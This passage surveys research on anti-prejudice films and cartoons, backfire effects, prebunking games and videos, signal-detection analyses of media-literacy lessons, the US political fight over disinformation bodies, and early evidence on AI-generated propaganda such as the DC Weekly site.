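The film hardly changed pupils' prejudice. Cooper and Schneider measured it with eight questions, including whether pupils crossed out "Jew" or "Sadie Goldberg" and whether they thought most Black people were lazy. The film made academic-course pupils less likely to agree with the claim about laziness, but it had no significant effect on the total score. Pupils who had learned how Hitler divided Germans were not significantly less prejudiced than those who had not.

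This result was much like that of the classroom experiments on propaganda lessons, where pupils learned to recognise techniques without clearly becoming harder to influence. Cooper and Schneider offered two explanations. Viewers were tired of films about Germany, and even took some newly shot scenes for old newsreel. Wartime propaganda had also taught Americans that Germans were a different kind of people, so a lesson about Germans did not seem to apply to them.

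Cooper and Schneider also noticed that the film failed mostly on opinions that few pupils held. They suggested that people with an unpopular view have already resisted a lot of pressure to give it up, but acknowledged that chance could also explain the pattern. On one measure, only 12% of pupils who had not seen the film gave the prejudiced answer about Black people. Even if the film had won over a quarter of pupils with that view, the figure would have fallen by only three points, which is too little to detect reliably in groups of this size.

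### The scenes that worked against the film

To show that fascism could grow in America, the film-makers relied almost entirely on the similarity between the two street speakers. But viewers noticed that the German crowd listens to its speaker, while the American crowd shrugs and drifts away. One viewer, who thought sidewalk speakers were harmless, said, "It reminded me of Columbus Circle." Another said that two men eating in the front row could not have been educated, because educated people would not stand there and eat. Of the 326 girls who filled in the questionnaire, 92 said that something in the film had suggested that what happened in Germany could not happen in America. They most often pointed to people's reactions to the American speaker.

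Mike was also a problem. He was supposed to bring prejudiced viewers with him when he changed his mind, but Cooper and Schneider found only one person who showed any attachment to him. Viewers thought him weak because he agreed first with the agitator and then with the professor. "Perhaps, if someone else spoke to him again," one said, he would have changed his mind again. Some girls did not know what a Mason was and guessed that it was a race or a religion, so they could not see why Mike objected to the speech.

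Hans, the bad example, was handsome and had a sweet wife and two small children. Girls in the audience whistled at him. Several viewers felt sorry for him and saw him as a typical German soldier, and one said the film gave "a sort of good side of the German soldier". The researchers suspected that this made people doubt stories of Nazi brutality, but they could not test the idea because the experimental questionnaire could not mention the film.

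In the most popular scene, a German professor ridicules the idea of a master race by pointing to pictures of Hitler, Goebbels and Goering, and then faces the Nazis who come to attack him. In the Program Analyzer sessions, 85% of the adults liked the scene or found it interesting. Yet in the school experiment no group of pupils became more likely to reject the idea of master races. The audiences were different, but judging the film by what viewers liked would have made this scene seem its most successful.

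### Mr Biggott and the evasion of propaganda

The American Jewish Committee had already run into similar trouble with cartoons. In 1945 it commissioned the *New Yorker* cartoonist Carl Rose to draw Mr Biggott, a prejudiced elderly man, and more than 80 newspapers received the drawings. JNS's *Confronting Hate exhibit portrays how AJC broached anti-Semitism during World War II* describes one in which he slips on a banana peel and demands "white, native-born, sixth-generation American stretcher-bearers". Readers were supposed to laugh at him and feel a little ashamed of sharing his opinions.

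Many didn't. Eunice Cooper, who later studied the film, and the social psychologist Marie Jahoda explained why in *The Evasion of Propaganda* (1947). They argued that prejudiced people often escape a message aimed at them by failing to understand it. Giner-Monfort (2024), in *The Bureau of Applied Social Research and Comics Studies in the 1940s*, summarises the process in four steps:

1. The reader understands the cartoon.
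2. The reader recognises the prejudice in it.
3. The reader disowns that prejudice.
4. The reader loses the original understanding of the cartoon.

The stretcher-bearer cartoon can illustrate how this might happen. A man who dislikes immigrants sees that Mr Biggott is being absurd about them, then realises he has said similar things himself. This is uncomfortable, so he looks for a difference between himself and Mr Biggott. Rose's drawing makes one easier to find, because Mr Biggott's good suit and cane mark him as a member of another class. The man, who is working class, decides that the cartoon makes fun of rich snobs, laughs, and keeps his opinion of immigrants.

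The evidence for evasion came mainly from interviews. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research questioned 160 white, non-Jewish working-class men in New York about three of the cartoons, for one to three hours each. According to Giner-Monfort, 31% misunderstood the cartoons completely. Another 33% gave what the researchers called a "boomerang" interpretation, taking Mr Biggott to be part of a plan to stir up racial trouble.

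Interviews like these are good for discovering how people misread a cartoon, because a reader may change his account of it halfway through the conversation. They can't show whether the cartoon changed anyone's prejudices, since there was no comparison group and nobody measured the men's opinions before and after. A man who believed that the cartoonist wanted to stir up hatred had misunderstood the drawing, but he may well have disapproved of that aim, so his boomerang interpretation does not mean that the cartoon had a boomerang effect and made him more prejudiced.

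The Bureau also surveyed 692 women in Decatur, Illinois. Only 5% answered correctly on all four points used to measure understanding, and 32% answered correctly on none. Women who were better educated or already opposed to antisemitism understood more. Cooper and Jahoda's theory of motivated evasion would predict that opponents of antisemitism understood the cartoons better, but they may simply have thought about antisemitism before and known what to look for. Researchers could have tested this by showing the same people an equally subtle cartoon on a subject they weren't prejudiced about. If the prejudiced readers had understood that one as well as everybody else, motivated evasion would be much more likely.

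Some of the confusion also came from the test. One question was whether Mr Biggott's views resembled those of various public figures, and respondents who did not know who the American fascists were could not answer correctly. The interviewed men may have understood more partly because discussing a cartoon for an hour teaches people how to read it, whereas newspaper readers look at it for a few seconds.

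The researchers advised the Committee to make the satire unmistakable, add a character who behaved well, and use comic strips instead of single drawings. This was sensible advice if confusion was the main problem, but people who misunderstood because they did not want to understand would have explained away a clearer drawing too.

### How common boomerang effects are

The evidence of a boomerang effect is stronger for *Don't Be a Sucker* than for the cartoons, because researchers compared randomly chosen groups. Among less prejudiced pupils, the film raised from 19% to 29% the share who thought hardly anyone in America would listen to a man spreading race hate. Father Coughlin's radio audience of many millions suggests they were wrong. Among minority pupils taking the commercial course, those who had seen the film were also significantly more likely to think that America had too many minorities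 for any one of them to be persecuted.

In both results, the film made pupils more complacent, not more prejudiced, and both came from particular subgroups. When the more and less prejudiced pupils are combined, the share who agreed that hardly anyone would listen rose only from about 25% to 28%, which could easily be chance. Cooper and Schneider had about twenty relevant questions and divided pupils by religion, prejudice and course. A hundred such comparisons of a film with no effect would produce about five "significant" differences, some of them in the wrong direction. Chance could explain a 10-point change in one subgroup, but the 26-point change among Protestants is too big to dismiss as chance.

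The boomerang is more believable because the interviews led the researchers to suspect it before they ran the experiment, and they wrote the question to check for it. The cause is also obvious. Viewers saw Americans ignoring an agitator and concluded that Americans ignore agitators. This explanation doesn't require viewers to have resented the message or defended a prejudice.

Recent research has mostly looked for a more defiant kind of boomerang, in which people hold their views more strongly after seeing evidence against them. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting the claim that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction made some American conservatives more likely to believe it. The finding became famous, but later researchers struggled to reproduce it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections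 on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that reliably backfired, even on subjects that divided the parties. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock measured opinions as well as factual beliefs in three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People tended to move a little towards the evidence they read, including those who had initially opposed it.

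Boomerangs of this defiant kind therefore seem to be rare after people read a short factual text. They may be more common when a message tells people how they ought to feel. In 2011 Lisa Legault and two colleagues in Toronto found that students who read a leaflet pressing them to comply with norms against prejudice showed more prejudice than students who had not read it. A leaflet about why tolerance might matter to them personally reduced prejudice. The groups were small, so this is much weaker evidence than the large experiments on corrections.

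None of these experiments tested a drama whose viewers had to work out the moral for themselves. The boomerang effect in *Don't Be a Sucker* came from one badly staged crowd scene, and the first-stage interviews were enough to reveal it. If the Army had held a few of these interviews before finishing the film, it could have reshot the scene with more people stopping to listen.

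## Prebunking and media-literacy programmes since 2016

American schools had largely given up propaganda analysis by the 1950s, but the false stories that spread on social media during the 2016 presidential election revived interest in it. This time the sponsors included technology companies. In April 2017 Facebook put "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of users' news feeds in 14 countries, and it also ran the tips as full-page newspaper advertisements in six countries. One tip was to be sceptical of headlines, because shocking claims that sound unbelievable probably are. Such advice on general habits for judging news is called media literacy.

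Psychologists at Cambridge preferred prebunking, which warns people about manipulation before they encounter it. They adapted McGuire's inoculation method to teach people to recognise manipulation techniques on any subject.

### Games and videos

In *Bad News*, an online game from 2018, the player creates fake news and tries to win followers without losing all credibility. The game takes about fifteen minutes and awards a badge for each of the six strategies it teaches: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization supported *Go Viral!*, a five-minute version about COVID-19 that covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian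 and Higham, 2023) reports that people had played *Bad News* more than a million times by the end of 2022.

To reach people who would not choose to play a game, the Cambridge group and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, made five animated videos of about ninety seconds each. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains one technique and how to answer it, and gives harmless examples, such as a self-contradictory argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes the videos and seven experiments on them. A later paper, *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues), reports tests of further videos, including ones on polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts.

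The new lists overlap only partly with the seven devices of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis.

| Institute's device, 1937 | Nearest modern technique |
|---|---|
| Name calling | Personal attacks (videos), discrediting opponents (*Bad News*) |
| Glittering generalities | Emotional language, though the modern lessons are mostly about fear and anger |
| Transfer | Impersonating a trusted person or organisation (*Bad News*) |
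| Testimonial | Fake experts (*Go Viral!* and the later videos) |
| Plain folks | None |
| Card stacking | None |
| Band wagon | None |
| None | False dichotomies, incoherence, scapegoating, conspiracy theories, polarisation, trolling |

Miller would have recognised some of the additions. Al Smith's claim that the country could have only one capital, "Washington or Moscow", is a false dichotomy, although the Institute classified it as name calling. The street speaker in *Don't Be a Sucker* uses scapegoating.

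The omissions from these lists matter more. Card stacking, the device Miller thought hardest to detect, is no longer included, so none of the lessons prepares people for messages that mislead by leaving things out. Plain folks is also gone, and the lists now cover techniques that frighten and divide people better than those that charm them.

Unlike the Institute, Jigsaw and the Cambridge psychologists also avoided teaching with live politics. Their examples are fictitious and funny, so that they don't look partisan or make viewers defensive. Lee and Lee had marked up Father Coughlin's actual speeches, and work like that made the Institute enemies. But viewers of the new videos have to notice for themselves when a politician they like uses the same technique as the cartoon.

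### What the video trials measured

Roozenbeek and colleagues ran six of their seven experiments online, with 6,464 Americans. Each person watched either one of the videos or a film about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. About half the posts used the technique in question, and the rest were similar but did not. The table gives the gain in people's ability to tell the two kinds apart, in standard deviations. A gain of 0.5 means the average person who saw the video did better than about 69% of those who did not, and 0.2 means better than about 58%.

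| Video | Spotting the technique | Judging which posts to trust | Choosing which posts to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Viewers got much better at what the video had taught them and a little better at using it. Roozenbeek and colleagues call the difference between viewers' ratings of manipulative and neutral posts "discernment", but they note that the manipulative posts were not always false. A true story told in furious language could count as manipulative, so these experiments can't show whether viewers became better at telling true claims from false ones.

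For the seventh experiment, the researchers ran two videos as advertisements on YouTube. Over fifteen days the ads reached about 5.4 million Americans, about 967,000 of whom watched one of the videos for at least thirty seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers one multiple-choice question about a headline. One such headline presented better schools and action on street crime as the only two choices. A matched group who had not seen a video got the same questions. In all, 22,632 people answered.

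On average the videos raised recognition of the techniques by about 5%. This was just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be worthwhile, and it came mostly from the video on false dichotomies. The video on emotional language made no significant difference to recognition of the technique in a headline about an airline whose kindness "will make you tear up". A thirty-second view cost about five cents, so $5 bought a hundred views and four or five extra correct answers.

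The true effect may be even smaller. YouTube let people skip the advertisement, so the treated group included only people willing to watch half a minute about manipulation, while the comparison group was not filtered in this way. The treated group may therefore have been more attentive, which could explain some of the small difference. Every headline in the test also used some manipulation technique, so viewers who had begun to see manipulation everywhere would not have scored lower for it.

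### Facebook's tips in the United States and India

Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) gave Facebook's tips a more demanding test in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. They used real headlines, some from mainstream outlets and some that fact-checkers had rated false. They showed the tips to randomly chosen participants and asked everyone how accurate the headlines were. One survey covered 4,907 Americans just after the 2018 midterm elections. Two others took place during India's 2019 election, one online with mostly well-educated people and one face to face in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh.

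| Share rating headlines accurate | Mainstream | False | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no tips | 57% | 32% | 25 points |
| United States, tips | 55% | 24% | 31 points |
| India online, no tips | 63% | 49% | 14 points |
| India online, tips | 60% | 44% | 16 points |
| India face to face, no tips | 72% | 62% | 10 points |
| India face to face, tips | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

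The tips had less effect online in India than in the United States, perhaps because only 28% of Indian recipients could answer questions about their content, compared with 66% of American recipients. In Uttar Pradesh, only 11% of participants used WhatsApp, and few had any practice judging headlines online.

The small loss of belief in mainstream news matters because most of the headlines people see are true. In the American results, the tips lost two correct judgements for every hundred mainstream headlines and gained eight for every hundred false ones. They would therefore make a reader less accurate overall if fewer than one headline in five were false, and for most Americans the share is much lower than that. Guess and colleagues checked this against records of what some participants read online, and estimated that the tips would still raise the share of stories people judge correctly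 from 62.9% to 64.6%. They found a gain because Americans get most of their news from well-known outlets, and belief in those did not seem to suffer. But the gain depends on a possible small benefit for those outlets, so a slightly different result there could turn it into a loss.

The researchers also looked at whether people went on to visit fewer false news sites, and found no measurable change.

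### Two ways to reject more lies

People may reject more lies because they have become better at telling lies from truth, or because they reject more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. As Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*, the theory grew out of work on radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was an aeroplane or static. An operator who reports every blip never misses a raid but sends up fighters needlessly, while one who waits for certainty misses real raids. These habits are separate from the operator's ability to tell aeroplanes from static.

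For news, the theory supposes that every claim strikes a person as more or less plausible, and that true claims on average feel more plausible than false ones, though the two overlap. The person accepts whatever lies above some personal threshold. Two quantities describe the result:

- *Discrimination* is how far apart true and false claims lie in the person's mind.
- *Response bias* is where the person puts the threshold. A strict threshold means calling many claims false, and a lenient one means calling many true.

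Take the share of true claims that somebody believes, *H*, and the share of false claims, *F*. Let *z* convert each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then

discrimination *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A positive *c* means a strict threshold. The formulas give these results for the two invented lessons used earlier to illustrate discernment and, very roughly, for the American headlines.

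| | True believed | False believed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson (invented) | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| After lesson A (invented) | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After lesson B (invented) | 45% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| United States, no tips | 57% | 32% | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| United States, tips | 55% | 24% | 0.83 | 0.29 |

Lesson B hardly changes discrimination but makes pupils much stricter about what they believe. Facebook's tips seem to have improved discrimination and also made people stricter. Subtracting the share of false items believed from the share of true items believed usually gives a similar result, but it can mislead at the extremes, because people who believe almost nothing can't show a large gap, however good their judgement is.

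*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third quantity, myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that suit one's own views and reject those that don't. Coughlin's antisemitic listeners had this kind of problem, and a lesson could improve the other two quantities without reducing this bias.

### The case that people only become more sceptical

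Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this kind of analysis to five published studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, in which people rated true and false items before and after playing. The original researchers focused mainly on the false items. One team left the ratings of true news out of its main analysis, and another did not report them.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured discrimination on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. Their scale for response bias runs from −1, the most lenient, to 1, the strictest.

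| Group | Discrimination before and after | Response bias before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 13,564 players, no control group | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 96 players | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Control group for these, 102 people | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 players | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Control group for these, 235 people | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

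The players became clearly less willing to judge items true, but their ability to tell true items from false ones improved hardly more than that of the control groups. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games might be counterproductive, since refusing to believe that vaccines work can do more damage than believing a false story about phone masts.

Four teams repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with more true tweets. In all four repeats, players believed fewer false tweets, but also fewer true ones, by the same or nearly the same amount. In an earlier experiment in India, players sorted Indian headlines more accurately after the game. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the experiment and found no evidence of this improvement.

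Whether a stricter threshold is bad depends on where people start. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, pooled 303 results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in nearly all of the results, but in 203 of the 303 they made more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news. A lesson that only makes people stricter therefore adds to the error they already tend to make more often.

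The objection also applies beyond games. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed posts on a mock Facebook page to about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The posts were fact-checks, tips or news reports about misinformation. People then rated three true claims and two false ones. In the United States, most of the posts reduced belief in the false claims, and most reduced belief in the true ones. In Poland, most of the posts reduced belief in the true claims, but only the fact-checks reduced belief in the false ones. In Hong Kong, none of the posts had a significant effect.

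The results for tips are milder than the paper's title suggests. The ordinary tips on spotting fake news slightly reduced Americans' belief in false claims and did not significantly reduce belief in true ones in any country. The researchers hoped their tips on spotting biased news would cause less scepticism, but these raised scepticism in both the United States and Poland. News reports about misinformation made readers doubt true claims, even when the reports said that false news was rare. Only the fact-checks improved Americans' ability to tell true claims from false ones, and none of the methods improved it in Poland.

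One explanation is that people normally assume others are telling the truth. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* explains that people made suspicious in experiments get better at catching lies but worse at recognising honest statements. Any warning that false news is everywhere is likely to make people somewhat suspicious. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that tips also made Americans reading about cancer doubt both accurate and inaccurate reports.

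### The reply

The psychologists behind the games changed them in response to the criticism. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises with feedback, and players became better at telling reliable items from unreliable ones. The change made sense because someone who learns only what manipulation looks like gets no practice in recognising honest news.

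In 2025 members of the same group responded with a much larger study, which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*). Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information, without making them more sceptical overall.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reports the opposite result. It pools 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and covers both media-literacy lessons and inoculation. People who received this training were no better at telling true from false and more likely to call things false. Paying people for correct answers did help them tell true from false, without changing how readily they called things false, which suggests that many could judge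 better if they made more effort.

Stafford points out that Simchon and colleagues used only experiments by their own research group. If the 33 studies share a flaw, their number adds little, and Stafford guesses that any such flaw lies in unrealistic test material. This is a reasonable worry for the videos, because the researchers wrote the posts in pairs, one with the technique and one without, so viewers who had just learned the technique had in effect been told how the two posts differed. Such cues are less reliable in real news, where a false story can be calm and dull and a true one can be furious.

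Both analyses could then be right. Training would help people pick out posts that resemble the training, and do much less for the rest of what they read. In the classroom experiments of the 1930s and 1940s, too, pupils did best when the test resembled the lessons. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) partly addressed the objection by testing *Bad News* players on false posts that had gone viral. Players resisted posts that used the game's techniques, but they were visitors to the game's website and so presumably more interested in the subject than most people.

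Both sides have commercial ties. A Jigsaw employee co-authored the video trials, and Hoes and colleagues disclosed funding from Meta, Facebook's parent company, in their *Author Correction* (2024).

Answering particular claims may be safer than teaching general wariness. In Hoes's study, only the fact-checks helped American participants tell true claims from false ones. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports a similar result for conspiracy theories, where checking specific dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging scepticism. This favours something like the *Boston Herald*'s rumour column over teaching the seven devices, although a fact-checker can only answer a claim that has already appeared.

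### From the questionnaire to the feed

Nearly all these experiments ask people to judge a post, which tells them that there is something to judge, whereas a social media feed does not. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested whether people who had learned about emotional manipulation would notice it unprompted and pass over it, and found that the training had limited effect. A British experiment had more favourable results. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, put 2,430 people on a simulated platform with real misinformation posts. Inoculation and labels marking posts as false both reduced engagement with the misinformation, and inoculation reduced it more.

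The evidence from a real platform is nearly worthless so far, as the researchers who collected it acknowledge. For *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Twitter in 2021 and 2022 and aimed them at followers of people who had posted misinformation. Half of those targeted were meant to be shown the video on emotional language, and half a video about how children learn. Afterwards the two groups behaved alike. In the first trial, links to unreliable sites made up about 0.47% of the tweets with links in both groups.

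But Twitter's privacy rules meant that only about 7.5% of the people on the researchers' lists could have seen a video. If it had cut viewers' links to unreliable sites by a fifth, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only 1.5%, from 0.47% to about 0.463%, too small a change to notice. Roozenbeek and colleagues also showed that they could have reported "significant" effects, some in opposite directions, by choosing to look at one hour, one day or the whole period.

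### How long the effects last

McGuire had expected protection to fade as people lost the motive to defend themselves, and most modern lessons fade quickly. A 2023 review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, covered 42 studies, of which 35 had measured effects only immediately. Where researchers did wait, they found this:

| Lesson | Time until the later test | What remained |
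|---|---|---|
| Video on emotional language | Within 48 hours | The effect had already decayed |
| Fact-checks, tips and news reports, United States | One week | Nothing measurable, good or bad |
| Facebook's tips, United States | About three weeks | About a third of the gain in discernment |
| Facebook's tips, India online | A few weeks | Nothing measurable |
| Writing to older relatives about false news, Hungary | Four weeks | Lower belief in false news, unchanged belief in true news |

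The scepticism wore off too. Americans who had read Facebook's tips no longer trusted mainstream headlines measurably less after three weeks.

*Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* reports the Hungarian result. Participants had to explain the matter to someone else, which takes more effort than watching a video, but the gain in discernment was small and held up clearly only for pro-government news. Reminders may also help, and Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises research that supports them.

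Longer courses may do better still. In 2019 the political scientist Sumitra Badrinathan gave people in Bihar, in eastern India, about an hour of in-person media-literacy training, which did not improve their ability to identify false stories. She and three colleagues then worked with the state government on a much larger experiment with about 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages. Those in the taught group took a course of several months on health misinformation. They became better at telling true claims from false ones, and the improvement was still there four months later. They also became better at judging political stories, which the course had not covered, and their parents improved as well.

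The Institute for Propaganda Analysis never ran this test on its own pupils. The result suggests that most modern programmes may be weak because they are too short, though a course in one Indian state can't show that pupils elsewhere, with more experience of the internet, would gain as much.

### The Disinformation Governance Board

The political backlash in the United States had little to do with any of these results. In February 2022 the Department of Homeland Security adopted a charter for a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate its work on false information aimed at Americans and the country's infrastructure. The department announced the board in late April and put Nina Jankowicz, a specialist in Russian disinformation, in charge. It paused the board three weeks later, Jankowicz resigned, and the department abolished the board on 24 August, according to CNN's *DHS shuts down disinformation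 board months after its efforts were paused* (2022).

Some of the attacks were personal, about Jankowicz's old tweets on the laptop of President Joe Biden's son, while others were about principle. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Turner, Katko on Suspension of DHS Disinformation Governance Board* (2022), two senior Republicans called the board "Orwellian" and "a political tool to be wielded by the party in control". Senator Mitt Romney thought the board would signal to the world that America was spreading propaganda at home, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), which also reported that twenty Republican state attorneys general had threatened to sue. Not all the critics were conservatives. AllSides' *DHS Folds Disinformation Board After Criticism Over Threat to Free Speech* (2022) also mentions civil liberties advocates and some current and former officials.

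The department's own terms gave them good reason to worry. Senators Grassley and Hawley quoted the definitions used by one of the agencies on the board, which covered false statements, deliberate deception and "malinformation", defined as "based on fact, but used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate". An official who may decide that a fact is out of context can treat a true statement as a threat. Britain's Silent Column had similarly grouped secrets, rumours and opinions together, in a month when the rumour about the *Lancastria* was true.

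On the other side, the department said the board had no power over what anybody posted. Bloomberg Government's *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board* describes the board's purpose as providing guardrails for work the department had been doing for years. If so, closing the board removed a check and left the work in place. The department's advisory council said there was no need for a separate board but called the underlying work "critical". Jankowicz blamed the department for explaining so little that opponents filled the gap, and Georgetown University's Free Speech Project takes a similar view in the title of its account, *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation* (2022).

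### Stanford, the State Department and the grants

Republicans then turned their attention to universities. The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019, studied abuse of online platforms. Before the 2020 election it joined other research groups in looking for false claims about voting and reporting them to the platforms. The platforms labelled, removed or restricted about a third of the links the groups reported. A House subcommittee under Jim Jordan subpoenaed the researchers and accused them of helping the government censor Americans, and conservative activists sued.

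In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding down the observatory. Its founder had left, and the university had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. Stanford denied that it was closing the observatory because of outside pressure and said that the founding grants were about to run out. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis had given both financial and political reasons for its own closure. Money and politics are hard to separate in both cases, because lawsuits are expensive and make donors nervous.

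The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked on propaganda from abroad, had also helped pay for prebunking, including *Harmony Square*, a game from the same Cambridge psychologists. Conservatives objected most to the centre's grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that had rated several right-leaning American news sites as risky places to advertise. The department said the money was for work abroad. Congress let the centre's authority lapse in December 2024, and the department moved some of the staff to a smaller office. Marco Rubio, secretary of state in Donald Trump's second administration, closed that office in April 2025, saying it had spent millions of dollars silencing Americans.

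Two days after Rubio's announcement, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, said it would end grants that did not fit its priorities, and named work on misinformation as an example. It said it would not support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech in favour of "a preferred narrative". The NSF's statement followed an executive order on censorship that Trump signed on the first day of his new term.

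The case for these steps rests on real events. Under Biden, White House officials pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to Jordan in August 2024 that they had objected even to humour and satire. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse. A state that can't lawfully ban a statement should not get it removed by asking a university to flag it and a company to delete it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court did not decide whether officials had broken the law, because it ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown that the government's conduct had caused the harm they complained of.

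Opponents of the closures reply that flagging a post is itself free speech, since platforms could ignore the researchers and often did. They add that Russia and China continued their influence operations after the State Department stopped tracking them. Ending the research grants is the hardest closure to justify on free-speech grounds. Showing volunteers a video and asking them about ten posts censors nobody, and the people most worried about officials steering public opinion have good reason to want to know whether such lessons make citizens doubt true news.

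## What AI changes about influence operations

*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) reports that by August 2025 the FBI, the US State Department and the federal cybersecurity agency had all cut the teams that shared information about foreign influence operations with companies, just as propagandists were taking up AI. C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the detection company Alethea, told Axios that AI had lowered the "cost of entry" enough for many more firms to sell such operations.

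AI could help an influence operation write more text for less money, tailor it to particular readers, or hold conversations with them. Researchers have measured all of these effects to some extent, though often with models that were out of date by late 2026. It is still mostly a forecast that many AI agents will soon work together as a fake crowd.

### A Russian site before and after AI

The best evidence on volume comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-run website that posed as an American news outlet. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected almost everything it published before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. Until September 2023 the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Then they began using AI to rewrite stories. One article from the first day of AI use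 still had a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained notes revealing the operators' instructions, such as to favour Republicans and be cynical about NATO.

The site published 22,889 articles between April and November 2023, or about 94 a day. After it switched to AI, its daily output was 2.4 times as high as in the busier months before the switch. Wack and colleagues chose those months because output had dropped just before the switch, and a comparison with that period would have made AI look even more productive. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time.

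Copying an article takes seconds, so AI can't have saved much writing time. It probably helped more by widening the range of other people's articles the operators could use. Before adopting AI, they needed stories that already had the right slant. Afterwards they could take a Fox News report or a Russian state media story and have the model add the slant or translate it. Wack and colleagues also found that topics became more varied, but their main measure was how many topics the average article mixed together, not how many the site covered. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site's coverage broadened.

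To see whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods made readers considerably more likely to agree with the claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The sample of articles was small and covered only one subject, so the result can't rule out a modest change in either direction.

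An earlier experiment also found GPT-3 roughly as persuasive as human propagandists. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles from real covert campaigns with GPT-3 articles on the same themes. About 24% of Americans who read no article agreed with the propagandists' claims, as did 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. Josh Goldstein cautioned, in an article by Hanks for The Debrief, that using AI does not by itself make a campaign effective.

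Both experiments gave people the articles to read, but propagandists find it hard to reach readers. Nobody knows how many Americans read DC Weekly's routine news. The operators seem to have wanted it mainly to make the site look real when they planted invented stories. They planted more than a dozen, and tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one about President Zelensky of Ukraine buying luxury yachts.

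Propagandists could produce plenty of text before AI, as Creel's committee showed in the First World War. During the 2016 American election, 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 posts, memes and other items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about two and a half items per person. A small firm using AI can now match that output, but it still has to find readers.

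### What AI companies have caught

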